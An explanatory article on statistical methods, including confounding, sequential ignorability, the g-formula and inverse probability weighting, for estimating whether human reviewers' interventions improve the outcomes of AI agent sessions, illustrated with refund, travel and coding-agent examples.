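# Estimating the effect of human interventions on AI agents when reviewers act on information the logs lack

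## Agents, reviewers and what the logs record

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a database, a web browser or a payment system, that does a task by choosing one action after another. Many organisations that deploy agents have a person, the reviewer, watch them. The reviewer can let an action go ahead, stop it, change it, correct the agent or finish the work by hand. Software logs much of what happens. The log includes runs in which the reviewer stepped in and runs in which nobody did, so it appears to offer evidence on whether stepping in improves results.

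Estimating the effect of a reviewer's intervention is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would have happened had somebody acted differently. It is difficult because reviewers step in when something looks wrong to them, rather than at random, and the log may not include what they noticed.

A session is one run of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final outcome (papers often say "trajectory" or "episode"). A reviewable step is a point in the session where a person could intervene. An intervention is an action by the reviewer that changes the session; plain approval does not count.

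### One session of a refund agent

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a coffee grinder arrived broken and that she has posted it back. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy and checks that the carrier has scanned the parcel. These actions only read data, so the shop lets them run unchecked. Then the agent proposes a full refund to her card, and the software pauses.

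LangChain's *Human-in-the-Loop*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, describes such a pause. The toolkit checks each proposed action against a configurable policy. If the policy requires review, the toolkit halts the run, saves its state and waits. The reviewer can approve the action, edit it before it runs, reject it with feedback, or reply directly if the agent was asking a question. A shop would probably also let the reviewer take the case away from the agent.

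In this session the reviewer's screen shows the customer's message, the order and the proposed refund. An hour ago a colleague in the warehouse phoned the reviewer to say that the returned box was empty, but the screen doesn't show this. She rejects the refund and tells the agent to ask for a photograph of the parcel. The customer never replies, and the case closes without a payment.

| Point in the session | What the log holds | What the log lacks |
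|---|---|---|
| Agent reads order, policy and parcel scan | Three tool calls and their results | Whether the reviewer was watching |
| Agent proposes a full refund | The action, the amount, the time | Anything the reviewer heard beforehand |
| Reviewer rejects it | "Reject", the time, the feedback text | The call from the warehouse |
| Agent asks for a photograph | The message, and no reply | Any later check with the warehouse |
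| Case closes | "Closed, no refund" | Whether that was the right decision |

Real logs can record less than this. According to documentation from the AI company Anthropic, its coding agent, Claude Code, exports an event for each decision on a permission request. Besides standard attributes, the event includes the time, its position in the session, the name of the tool, "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision, which may not be a person. It has no field for a reason. Spencer Niemi, in a guide on the website of the software company Elastic, notes that users must switch this telemetry on and that by default it hides both prompts and the arguments of tool calls. With the default settings, an analyst could see that a user had refused a shell command but not which command it was.

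The source field matters because an "accept" that comes from a configuration rule means that nobody looked at that step. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule to let some shell commands through without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Robotics offers a better model of record-keeping. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends recording the autonomous, human and resumed stretches of a run separately, along with what triggered the takeover, the proposed and executed actions, and the outcome. If an operator saves a cup from falling and the robot then finishes washing it alone, the run still counts as assisted. The distinction between proposed and executed actions also matters for refunds. If a reviewer halves a refund and the log stores only the payment that went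 out, the session looks like one the agent completed unaided.

### What stays out of the log

The call from the warehouse is an unrecorded signal, which is information the reviewer used that is not in the logged history. The logged history is everything the session's record contained before the decision. A message in the team's chat channel would also be an unrecorded signal, and so would the reviewer's memory that this customer has returned four grinders since spring.

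Some of the signals reviewers act on are known only to them. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 web tasks alongside an agent, for a total of 400 sessions, and asked them why they had intervened. Many interventions corrected an error or broke a loop that a log would usually show. But participants also said they often didn't state a preference, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent going against it. Others stopped the agent pre-emptively because mistakes in an earlier session had already forced them to repeat the task.

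Logs contain little evidence of how carefully a reviewer checked an action before accepting it. A reviewer who reads a proposed refund closely and finds it sound produces the same "accept" as one who clicks while talking to a colleague. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The company suspects that many people approve the permission prompts by reflex, but in a log of decisions their approvals look the same as those of people who read every command and found nothing to object to.

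Logs can also miss entire interventions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to log them publicly. The collection leaves out the images that users attached to their prompts, and it can miss sessions that users abandoned. Giving up on the agent and writing the code oneself is one of the most drastic interventions, so missing these sessions is a significant gap. The captured sessions average 73.2 on a 100-point scale of success. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 65.9 if missing abandoned sessions made up a tenth of all sessions and scored zero.

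### Potential outcomes, confounding and prediction

When the refund agent paused, the reviewer could reject the refund, and the shop would keep its money, or approve it, and the shop would probably pay for an empty box. Statisticians call these results potential outcomes, meaning the outcomes a session would have under each stated sequence of interventions. The effect of the reviewer's decision in this session is the difference between the two outcomes, only one of which happened.

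Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, faced this problem when they built a small model to vet a coding agent's actions before execution. They needed examples of steps where someone should intervene. Each logged decision, they write, "reveals only its realized continuation", so they labeled steps by judging them in hindsight, without measuring differences between outcomes. These judgments were also difficult to make. A language model proposed the labels, and human auditors rejected 25.3% of the candidate interventions.

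Analysts can't measure the effect of an intervention from a single session, so they compare groups of sessions. These comparisons can be misleading because of confounders, which are causes that affect both the treatment and the outcome. For example, people who spent last night in hospital are more likely to die this month than people who slept at home, mostly because illness both puts people in hospital and kills them. In the refund case, the empty box is a confounder because it made the reviewer more likely to reject and made a bad outcome more likely whatever she did.

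Predicting an outcome is also different from finding its causes. If customers who write in capital letters complain more often, a shop could use the capitals to forecast complaints, but converting the messages to lower case would not prevent any. Models of reviewers have the same limitation. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict, step by step, when a user would intervene, and improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4% over the untuned models. Such a model estimates when users intervene, but it can't show whether intervening improved the session. When Guo and colleagues built the predictions into live agents, users rated those agents 36.8% more useful. This is encouraging for the design of agents that ask at sensible moments, but the ratings don't measure how interventions affect task outcomes.

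### Why intervened sessions often end worse

An invented example shows how misleading a raw comparison can be. A travel agency's AI agent books 1,000 trips, of which 200 are hard (several countries, visas, a tight budget) and 800 are simple. Reviewers intervene mostly in the hard trips.

| Trips | Sessions | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, reviewer intervened | 160 | 80 | 50% |
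| Hard, no intervention | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Simple, reviewer intervened | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Simple, no intervention | 760 | 684 | 90% |
| All with intervention | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| All without | 800 | 696 | 87% |

Sessions with an intervention succeed 28 percentage points less often than sessions without one. But if we assume that, among trips of the same kind, only chance decided where reviewers intervened, then intervening raises the success rate by 20 points on hard trips and 5 points on simple ones. The average gain, weighted by the number of trips of each kind, is 8 points, so the raw comparison has the wrong sign.

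The correction is easy because the log records which trips are hard. If reviewers had learned this from phone calls instead, the analyst would have only the last two rows. The standard estimators extend the same correction to sessions with many steps, and they have the same requirement. At every step, the reviewer's decision must be independent of the potential outcomes, given the logged history. This condition is called sequential ignorability.

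Evidence from real sessions fits this pattern. *SWE-chat* used a language model to score how well each session went, and Baumann and colleagues read the 50 with the lowest scores. One of the most common failures was that the user interrupted and ended the session before the agent delivered anything useful. Some of these users may have been right to stop a session that was wasting time, but a naive analysis would count all such sessions as evidence against interrupting.

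*Atria Dawn* (2026) reports on a model and on its developers' study of their own use of agents. The developers asked staff about the most consequential difficulty in each task. Of 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty and response, 76.0% moved forward through human help. People often helped by adding context or clarifying requirements (35.2% of the tasks) and rarely by taking over (0.7%). These figures rely on recollection and cover only tasks that ran into difficulty, so they cannot be compared with trouble-free tasks to estimate the effect of the help.

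A subtler problem arises when the intervention itself affects how the outcome is scored. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, used a classifier to look for signs that a session had gone wrong, and one of those signs was the user pushing back on the output. That is defensible for the study's purpose, which was to compare novices with experts. But if someone used the same score to evaluate corrections, they would find corrections associated with failure partly because the score counts pushback as a sign of failure.

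Timing makes the analyst's problem harder. Zhao and colleagues cite an examination of 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In half the runs, the decisive error had occurred by step 7 and recovery was no longer possible by about step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. A reviewer who intervened in time would often have been acting on a hunch or outside knowledge, before the record showed anything wrong.

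### Usage figures and their limits

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of how often people intervene. It drew on millions of interactions, and for Claude Code the company could follow whole sessions. New users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn is the work that follows one instruction. Experienced users interrupted in around 9%. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users approved every action automatically rose from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve actions one at a time, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

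That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of experience. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input anyway, and that the product's default settings make newcomers more likely to approve each action.

The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 5% because the user had changed the requirements. Claude, the company's own model, classified the reasons by reading the interruptions and the surrounding session. The 32% matters most here because the log lacked this context until the user typed it, after deciding to interrupt. An analyst who reconstructs the log as it stood before the interruption will not find that context.

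Anthropic sees much less when customers build their own agents on its models. It cannot reliably link separate requests into sessions, and an agent that seems to run alone may have people reviewing its work downstream, where Anthropic can't see them. For example, if a clerk checks every refund before the bank pays it, Anthropic's logs show no human intervention.

The study also reports that, inside the company, interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A more capable model would produce both changes by itself, because it succeeds more often and gives people fewer reasons to step in. Staff may also have learned to write better instructions. The trend therefore doesn't show that intervening had been holding the agent back, or that it no longer mattered. The two figures cover different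 work, since the success rate is only for the hardest tasks. Estimating the effect of interventions would require knowing how the December sessions would have gone with more or fewer of them.

In earlier data from Anthropic, the tasks changed over the same period as the number of human turns. The company compared internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025 and found that human turns per transcript had fallen from 6.2 to 4.1. Over those six months, the estimated complexity of the tasks rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the share of transcripts devoted to building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%.

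In *SWE-chat*, whose figures run into September 2026, users of Claude Code interrupted 4.5% of turns. In about another 46%, they pushed back after the agent had finished its turn, by correcting or rejecting the result or reporting a failure. The intervention rate is therefore about 5% or 50%, depending on whether pushback counts, so analysts need to define an intervention as well as choose which effect to estimate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks among the company's researchers involved at least one intervention. This figure covers only successful tasks. It may be evidence that help is needed, but if failed tasks had interventions just as often, it would not show whether intervening made success more likely.

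Products can also change during the period a log covers. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic changed the default mode for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, except for users who had chosen another default. In the new mode, an automated check replaces most permission prompts. A log that spans that date will probably show fewer human rejections afterwards, even if users' judgment and the agent's behaviour did not change.

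## Choosing which effect to estimate

An online shop may ask whether its reviewers' interventions help because it is deciding whether to stop paying for review, extend review to every refund, or let software choose which refunds a person looks at. A manager might only want to know whether one particular rejection was right. These questions need different comparisons, and the same interventions can look valuable in one comparison and almost worthless in another.

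*Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) distinguishes questions about future cases from questions about past ones, and questions about individuals from questions about groups. Analysts can use the usual methods for evaluating a policy from logs to answer questions about future groups. The manager's question is about one past session. To answer it, an analyst would have to hold fixed everything specific to that session, including things nobody recorded, and change only the reviewer's decision. The effects below are averages over many sessions, which are less demanding to estimate.

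### Five effects in words and symbols

Step t is the t-th reviewable step of a session. Hₜ is the logged history at that step, and Aₜ is the reviewer's decision, 1 for an intervention and 0 for none. Y is the session's outcome, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. Yₜ(a; π) is the potential outcome if the session runs as it did up to step t, the decision at step t is a, and all later decisions follow policy π. E[X] is the average of X, and E[X | C] is the average of X over cases that meet condition C.

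The narrowest question is about a single intervention. Statisticians call the effect of one decision in a sequence a blip. If reviewers carry on afterwards as they usually do, the blip at steps with history h is

b(h; current) = E[Yₜ(1; current) − Yₜ(0; current) | Hₜ = h].

If nobody intervenes again in that session, it is

b(h; never) = E[Yₜ(1; never) − Yₜ(0; never) | Hₜ = h].

The effect of a reviewer's intervention can differ greatly depending on whether later reviewers remain in place. Suppose two reviewers check a faulty refund, a rejection by either prevents the loss, and the second reviewer catches 90% of the faulty refunds that reach her. With her in place, a rejection by the first reviewer raises the chance of avoiding the loss from 90% to 100%. Without her, it raises the chance from 0% to 100%. A shop deciding how much to spend on training the first reviewer needs the 10-point figure,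 unless it also plans to remove the second. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Dynamic Treatment Effects via g-Estimation* (Lewis and Syrgkanis, 2020) allows any policy to govern the later steps, so an analyst could also estimate what an intervention adds when a planned new review rule will follow it.

A broader question is what a whole intervention policy achieves. Its value is V(π) = E[Y(π)], the average outcome if every session followed π, and its gain over never intervening is

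V(π) − V(never).

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, define both kinds of blip and this gain for AI agents, and estimate them in experiments that randomise reviews. They warn that the blips do not generally add up to the gain, because an early intervention changes which steps come later. In the two-reviewer case, either rejection adds 100 points if nobody else intervenes, but a policy of rejecting at both reviews gains 100, not 200. A policy that intervenes only after an earlier intervention never intervenes at all, so its gain is zero even if intervening at those later steps would help a lot.

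The fourth effect covers only the steps where reviewers did intervene:

E[Yₜ(1; current) − Yₜ(0; current) | Aₜ = 1].

Epidemiologists call this the effect of treatment on the treated. It is easy to confuse with the blip, partly because definitions of the blip vary. In *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014) define it as an average over people who share a history and also received the treatment, whereas Sawarni and colleagues average over everyone with the same history. The two definitions give the same number if reviewers act only on information in the log, but different numbers if reviewers have private information about where an intervention would do most good.

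Finally, a shop can compare current practice with no intervention at all:

E[Y] − V(never).

Of the comparisons between whole policies, only the one between the reviewers' actual policy and never intervening has a single unknown. The average outcome under the actual policy, E[Y], is the average outcome in the log. The unknown is the average outcome if reviewers never intervened, and the log supplies part of it, because it records how sessions without interventions ended. The analyst needs to work out only how the other sessions would have ended if reviewers had left them alone.

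### The hidden-warning example

In an invented numerical example of these effects, monitoring software flags one step in every session, and all the flagged steps look the same in the log. At half of these steps, the reviewer has received a warning that isn't in the log, such as a phone call about an empty box.

| Flagged steps | Share of steps | Success without intervention | Success with intervention | Reviewers intervene at |
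|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning outside the log | 50% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| No warning | 50% | 80% | 90% | 20% |

No real log would contain both success columns for the same steps, but with both we can calculate the true effects. Always intervening would succeed in 70% of sessions (the average of 50% and 90%), and never intervening would succeed in 50% (the average of 20% and 80%).

Reviewers intervene at half of all flagged steps, and four in five of the steps where they intervene carry a warning. An intervention raises the success rate by 30 points where there is a warning and by 10 where there is none, so the average effect at the steps reviewers chose is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 points. Under current practice, sessions with a warning succeed 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 20 = 44% of the time and sessions without one succeed 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 80 = 82% of the time, for an average of 63%. The same number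 of interventions at random steps would give 60%, halfway between the success rates from always intervening and never intervening.

| Comparison | Success rates | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Always intervening against never | 70% and 50% | +20 points |
| With against without, where reviewers intervened | 58% and 32% | +26 points |
| Current practice against never | 63% and 50% | +13 points |
| Reviewers' choice against as many random interventions | 63% and 60% | +3 points |

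All four correctly answer "do interventions help?", although a raw comparison of the logged sessions would show a 10-point loss. Each session has only one flagged step, so what happens afterwards makes no difference, and both kinds of blip equal 20 points when averaged over all flagged steps. Under Vansteelandt and Joffe's definition, the blip is 26 points. Averaging that effect over all sessions gives 13 points, because reviewers intervene in half of them.

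Which effect matters depends partly on what interventions cost. The interventions reviewers now make add 26 successes per hundred, while the ones they skip would add only 14 per hundred, because a fifth of those steps carry a warning. If an intervention costs less than 14% of what a success is worth, the shop should intervene at every step. If it costs more than 26%, the shop should stop intervening. At costs between those limits, current practice is better than either alternative.

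The 3 points measure what the reviewers' choice of steps adds. They would matter to a company that wanted software to choose the steps and people to correct them. The flagged steps look identical in the log, so software that picked half of them would do no better than chance. Reviewers who followed the warnings perfectly would reach 65%, so even perfect selection is worth only 5 points here, and most of the benefit comes from intervening at all.

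Two ways of working can also rank differently depending on whether the effect is averaged over interventions or over all sessions. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had language models act as teachers for a weaker model, and compared each answer after an intervention with the one the weaker model had reached alone. Teachers that watched the reasoning unfold intervened on 90% of problems and raised accuracy on those problems by 20 points. Teachers that first saw the complete attempt, and whether it was right, intervened on 54% and raised accuracy on those by 30 points. The second group therefore gained more per intervention but less over all problems, roughly 16 points (0.54 × 30) against 18 (0.90 × 20).

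### Corrected errors and prevented failures

Counting the errors that reviewers correct, instead of making these comparisons, overstates the benefit of review if the agent would have fixed some of those errors itself. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents fix their own errors. Its dataset, ReInBench, covers 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. An error counted as resolved once the record showed that it no longer hindered the agent.

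Agents resolved 725 of the 1,403 errors without outside help. They resolved 54.8% of errors in a group of tasks that used desktop programs and browsers, and 32.8% in a second group that used only websites. The median recovery took two steps in the first group and three in the second, though one recovery took 78. If a reviewer had corrected every error in the first group as soon as it appeared, more than half of the corrections would have been for errors the agent would have fixed without help.

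The rate also depended on the model. On the first group of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 65.9% of its errors, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 45.6%. Counting corrections would therefore probably overstate the reviewer's contribution more for the newer model.

Fixing every error does not guarantee that an agent completes the task, and agents sometimes complete it without fixing any. Among the 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task in 60.0% of those where they resolved every error, 18.0% where they resolved some and 20.6% where they resolved none.

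These completion rates do not measure the effect of fixing errors, because an easy task makes both recovery and completion more likely. Duan and colleagues also did not intervene. Human reviewers may be good at spotting the errors an agent will not recover from, in which case they would waste fewer corrections than the recovery rates suggest.

Interventions can also ruin sessions that were going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small language model that predicted failures and then either undid the agent's last action or warned it. A recovery is a task that fails without the critic and succeeds with it, and a disruption is the reverse. If p is the share of tasks that fail without the critic, r the share of those failures that become recoveries, and d the share of successes that become disruptions,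 then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d.

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the failure rate p was about 89%, the recovery rate r was 12% and the disruption rate d was 56%, which gives a gain of about 4.5 points. The critic helped only because the agent failed so often. With the same r and d, it would have done net harm at any failure rate below about 82%. On a question-answering test, one agent succeeded 64% of the time alone, and even the least harmful version of the critic lowered its success rate by 25.5 points, although the critic predicted that agent's failures well. Human reviewers will have different recovery and disruption rates, but the same formula applies.

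A log holds only one run of each session, so it cannot show which sessions were recoveries and which were disruptions. Even the true averages would not show this. In the hidden-warning example, the rise from 20% to 50% at warned steps could mean that interventions rescue 30 sessions in 100 and ruin none, or that they rescue 50 and ruin 20. A shop would probably want to know which, because customers whose sessions were ruined could fairly complain.

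### Eligible steps

Analysts also have to decide which steps to study. The rule for choosing them should use only what the log held before the reviewer decided, for instance "the agent proposes a refund of more than $50". If the rule depends on later events, interventions can affect which sessions enter the sample. *SWE-Together* (2026), a coding-agent test built from real sessions, leaves out those in which the user wrote most of the final change. This is reasonable for testing agents, but it would remove many takeovers from a study of interventions. Similarly, according to *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agent sessions on GitHub, the SWE-chat collection leans towards successful sessions because developers had to commit the logging tool's checkpoints.

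Even with a sound rule, interventions can change how many eligible steps a session has. If a rejection makes the agent try four more refunds, that session adds four more steps to the average. Sawarni and colleagues average over steps, which gives more weight to sessions with more eligible steps. A shop that cares equally about every customer might prefer to average over sessions.

### Kinds of intervention

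Potential outcomes make sense only if "intervening" means something definite. The formal condition, consistency, requires that the observed outcome of a session that received decision a equal its potential outcome under a. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, show how a vague treatment undermines this. They imagine a man who gains 20 kg by exercising less and has a fatal heart attack, but who would have survived the same gain from eating more. "The outcome if he gains 20 kg" therefore has no single value. Neither does "the outcome if the reviewer rejects the refund", because she might explain what is wrong or leave the agent to guess.

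*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which uses recorded sessions to simulate users of coding agents, has separate codes for correcting the agent, objecting, questioning, reverting its work and repeating a request. Studies also differ on what counts as an intervention. Sawarni and colleagues count a review as one even if the reviewer then approves the action. Their estimates therefore include reviews that changed nothing and are not comparable with estimates of the effect of rejections and edits.

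Pooling different kinds of intervention is sometimes acceptable. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) uses the example of surgery, where each surgeon is a version of the treatment. If the choice of surgeon doesn't affect the outcome being studied, pooling does no harm, though a choice that doesn't affect survival may still affect some other outcome. If the choice does affect the outcome, the pooled effect is an average over the surgeons patients actually get, which may be what a patient who cannot choose a surgeon wants to know.

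The pooled effect of interventions depends on the mix of corrections and takeovers. Suppose corrections raise success by 10 points and takeovers by 40, wherever reviewers use them, and reviewers make four corrections for every takeover. The pooled effect is 16 points. If a new policy makes half of all interventions takeovers, it rises to 25, although neither kind works better. The effect also depends on which reviewers handle which sessions. Hernán and Robins describe two imaginary trials with the same patients and the same written protocol. Almost nobody dies in the trial that sends high-risk patients to experienced surgeons, while many die in the one that assigns surgeons without regard to risk.

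At a minimum, blocks, corrections and takeovers need separate estimates, because the outcome still depends on the agent's work after a correction but mostly on the person's work after a takeover.

### Outcomes, time windows and blocked actions

The outcome needs a time window as well as a definition. A refund case may close today and come back as a payment dispute in two months. *SWE-WhatIf* lists actions whose harm appears only later, such as work that somebody has to redo. In the experiments by Teo and colleagues, interventions raised accuracy on the original problem but did not reliably help the weaker model with related new problems. An analyst who measured only accuracy on the original problem would overestimate what the interventions achieved.

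The window for measuring outcomes should start at the reviewable step and be equally long whether or not the reviewer intervenes. Otherwise, cancelling a session also shortens the time in which something could go wrong. Cancelled sessions also need an outcome, and whether the customer's problem was solved is usually a better one than whether the agent finished.

Blocked actions are harder to score because the log cannot contain their results. This gap makes reviewers look better than they are. If a reviewer approves a fraudulent refund, the loss may eventually appear in the accounts, but if she rejects an honest one, the log shows an avoided payment, and nothing marks the rejection as a mistake unless the customer complains. If a shop judged reviewers only by money lost to fraud, a reviewer who rejected every refund would get a perfect score. The outcome measure therefore also has to include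 the harm from wrongful blocks.

The shop can sometimes find out what a blocked action would have led to, because the outcome depends on a fact that the reviewer's decision doesn't change. For example, warehouse staff can open a returned box whether or not the shop has paid the refund. If they record what is inside, the analyst learns whether approving the refund would have been a mistake. But when a reviewer stops an agent from sending an email, nobody can find out how the recipient would have replied.

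## Estimators for logs that contain everything the reviewers used

After choosing an effect and an outcome, an analyst must estimate how sessions would have ended under a policy that the reviewers did not follow. The standard estimators assume sequential ignorability, which the phone call about the empty box would violate. Comparing sessions of the same kind worked for the travel agency, but even when the assumption holds, this correction fails if an early intervention changes what a later reviewer sees.

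### Two interventions and an error flag

Suppose a company has logged 10,000 sessions of a coding agent. The agent first drafts a plan, and a reviewer edits the plan in half the sessions, chosen effectively at random. The agent then writes the code, and an automated check sometimes raises an error flag, which goes into the log. Flags appear in 50% of the sessions with an unedited plan and 20% of those with an edited one. Finally, a reviewer corrects the code in 80% of flagged sessions and 20% of unflagged ones.

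Unflagged sessions succeed 90% of the time, whether or not anyone corrects the code. Flagged sessions succeed 40% of the time without a correction and 60% with one.

| Plan edited | Error flag | Code corrected | Sessions | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| No | No | No | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% |
| No | No | Yes | 500 | 450 | 90% |
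| Yes | Yes | No | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 800 | 480 | 60% |
| Yes | No | No | 3,200 | 2,880 | 90% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 800 | 720 | 90% |

Neither intervention ever does harm in this example, but the 1,600 sessions with both interventions succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 80% for the 2,500 sessions with neither. The raw comparison makes review appear to lower the success rate by 5 percentage points because reviewers corrected code mostly in sessions where the flag had already indicated a problem.

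Adjusting for the flag, the obvious remedy, leaves out the benefit of plan edits, because plan edits help by preventing flags and the adjustment compares only sessions with the same flag status. Among flagged sessions with corrected code, the success rate is 60% whether or not a reviewer edited the plan, and the two rates also match in every other pair of rows. A regression of success on the two interventions and the flag therefore gives plan edits a coefficient of exactly zero.

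Dropping the flag from the regression doesn't work either, because code corrections then look harmful. Among sessions with unedited plans, those with corrected code succeed 66% of the time and the others 80%. Among sessions with edited plans, the rates are 75% and 87%. No single regression of this kind can estimate both effects, because the analyst has to adjust for the flag to estimate the effect of correcting code and must leave it out to estimate the effect of editing plans.

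Epidemiologists met this problem in studies of factory workers. As *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* explains, workers who leave their jobs receive no further exposure to a suspect chemical, and disabled workers tend to leave. Leaving work therefore determines later exposure and predicts death. If earlier exposure made people ill enough to leave, job status plays the same role as the error flag. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, state the general rule that standard adjustment is biased when earlier treatment affects a confounder of later treatment. Agent logs will nearly always have this structure, because most interventions are meant to change what the agent does next.

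### The g-formula

In 1986, the epidemiologist James Robins published a solution now known as the g-formula. The analyst first finds how often flags would appear under the policy, then averages the success rates of flagged and unflagged sessions, weighting them by those proportions.

Write A₁ for the decision about the plan, L for the flag, A₂ for the decision about the code and Y for success. A policy π sets the plan decision to a₁ and the code decision to π₂(l), which may depend on the flag. Its value follows in four steps:

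1. E[Y(π)] = E[Y(π) | A₁ = a₁], because sequential ignorability makes the plan decision independent of the potential outcomes.
2. This equals Σₗ P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) × E[Y(π) | A₁ = a₁, L = l], which splits the average by flag status.
3. Adding the condition A₂ = π₂(l) to the last term changes nothing, because the code decision is also independent of the potential outcomes once the flag and the plan decision are known.
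4. In sessions that followed the policy at both steps, Y(π) is the outcome in the log, by consistency.

The result contains only quantities that the analyst can count:

V(π) = Σₗ P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) × E[Y | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = π₂(l)].

If nobody intervenes, half the sessions raise a flag and succeed 40% of the time, and the other half succeed 90% of the time. The value is therefore 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%.

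| Policy | Sessions flagged | Success if flagged | Success if unflagged | Policy value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 50% | 40% | 90% | 65% |
| Correct the code only if flagged | 50% | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| Edit every plan, never correct code | 20% | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Always intervene at both steps | 20% | 60% | 90% | 84% |

Always intervening therefore gains 19 points over never intervening, whereas the raw comparison showed a loss of 5. Editing plans alone gains 15 points and correcting flagged code alone gains 10, but the two together gain less than 25 because editing plans reduces the number of flags. A company that edits every plan and corrects only flagged code would also reach 84%, with a fifth as many code corrections. Current practice succeeds 78.1% of the time, 13.1 points better than no review.

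The policy "correct the code only if flagged" is dynamic, since the second decision depends on what happened after the first. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) point out in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* that the best policy for a drug is almost always dynamic, because doctors must stop treatment when toxicity develops. The same is probably true of review, because it costs money and can ruin sessions that were going well.

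Unlogged causes of the outcome do not bias the g-formula's estimate unless they also influenced the reviewers. In a different hypothetical log, plan edits have no effect on success and nobody corrects code. Half the tasks are hard, but the reviewers cannot tell which, and the log does not record it. Hard tasks always raise a flag and succeed 50% of the time. Easy tasks raise a flag only when the plan is unedited, and succeed 90% of the time.

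Among flagged sessions, those with unedited plans succeed 70% of the time because half of them are easy. Those with edited plans are all hard and succeed 50% of the time. Adjusting for the flag by regression therefore makes editing plans look harmful. The g-formula correctly gives 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 90 = 70% with edits and 70% without them.

With 50 reviewable steps instead of two, the analyst can't list every possible history. One approach would be to model how each history leads to the next and simulate sessions forward, but this requires a model of everything the agent might write. It is usually easier to work backward:

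1. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the history at the last step and the decision made there.
2. For every session, replace that decision with the one the policy would make, and record the predicted outcome.
3. Fit a model that predicts this recorded number from the history and decision one step earlier.
4. Repeat until the first step, then average the predictions over all sessions.

Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, build their estimators from sequences of regressions like these, partly because analysts can run them in ordinary statistical software.

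The approach depends on correct models, and a large log doesn't make up for wrong ones. Richardson and Rotnitzky describe one such failure, the null paradox. Even if no intervention has any effect, the chance of a flag can depend on earlier interventions, and so can the success rate among flagged sessions, as it did in the example with hard and easy tasks. The two dependences cancel exactly in the true g-formula, but standard models of the flag and the outcome usually can't reproduce the cancellation. When they can't, the probability of finding an effect that doesn't exist approaches 1 as the number of sessions grows. This is a bigger concern for companies with millions of logged sessions than for clinical researchers.

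### Inverse probability weighting

Instead of modelling outcomes, the analyst can model the reviewers. The idea is to keep only the sessions that happened to follow the policy and to give extra weight to the kinds of session that rarely did. Each one gets a weight of 1 divided by the probability of the decisions that reviewers actually made in it:

W = 1 / [P(A₁ | H₁) × P(A₂ | H₂) × …].

Sessions that departed from the policy at any step get a weight of zero. The estimate is the average of W × Y over all sessions.

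Only the 2,500 untouched sessions count toward the estimate for the policy of never intervening. A reviewer left the plan alone with probability 0.5, and then left the code alone with probability 0.2 if there was a flag and 0.8 if there wasn't. The probability of being untouched is therefore 0.1 for sessions with a flag and 0.4 for those without, so their weights are 10 and 2.5.

| Untouched sessions | Number | Weight | Weighted sessions | Weighted successes |
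|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 2,000 | 2.5 | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Total | 2,500 | | 10,000 | 6,500 |

The answer is again 65%. Weighting raises the share of flagged sessions among the untouched ones from a fifth to a half, which is what it would be if nobody intervened and every session were untouched.

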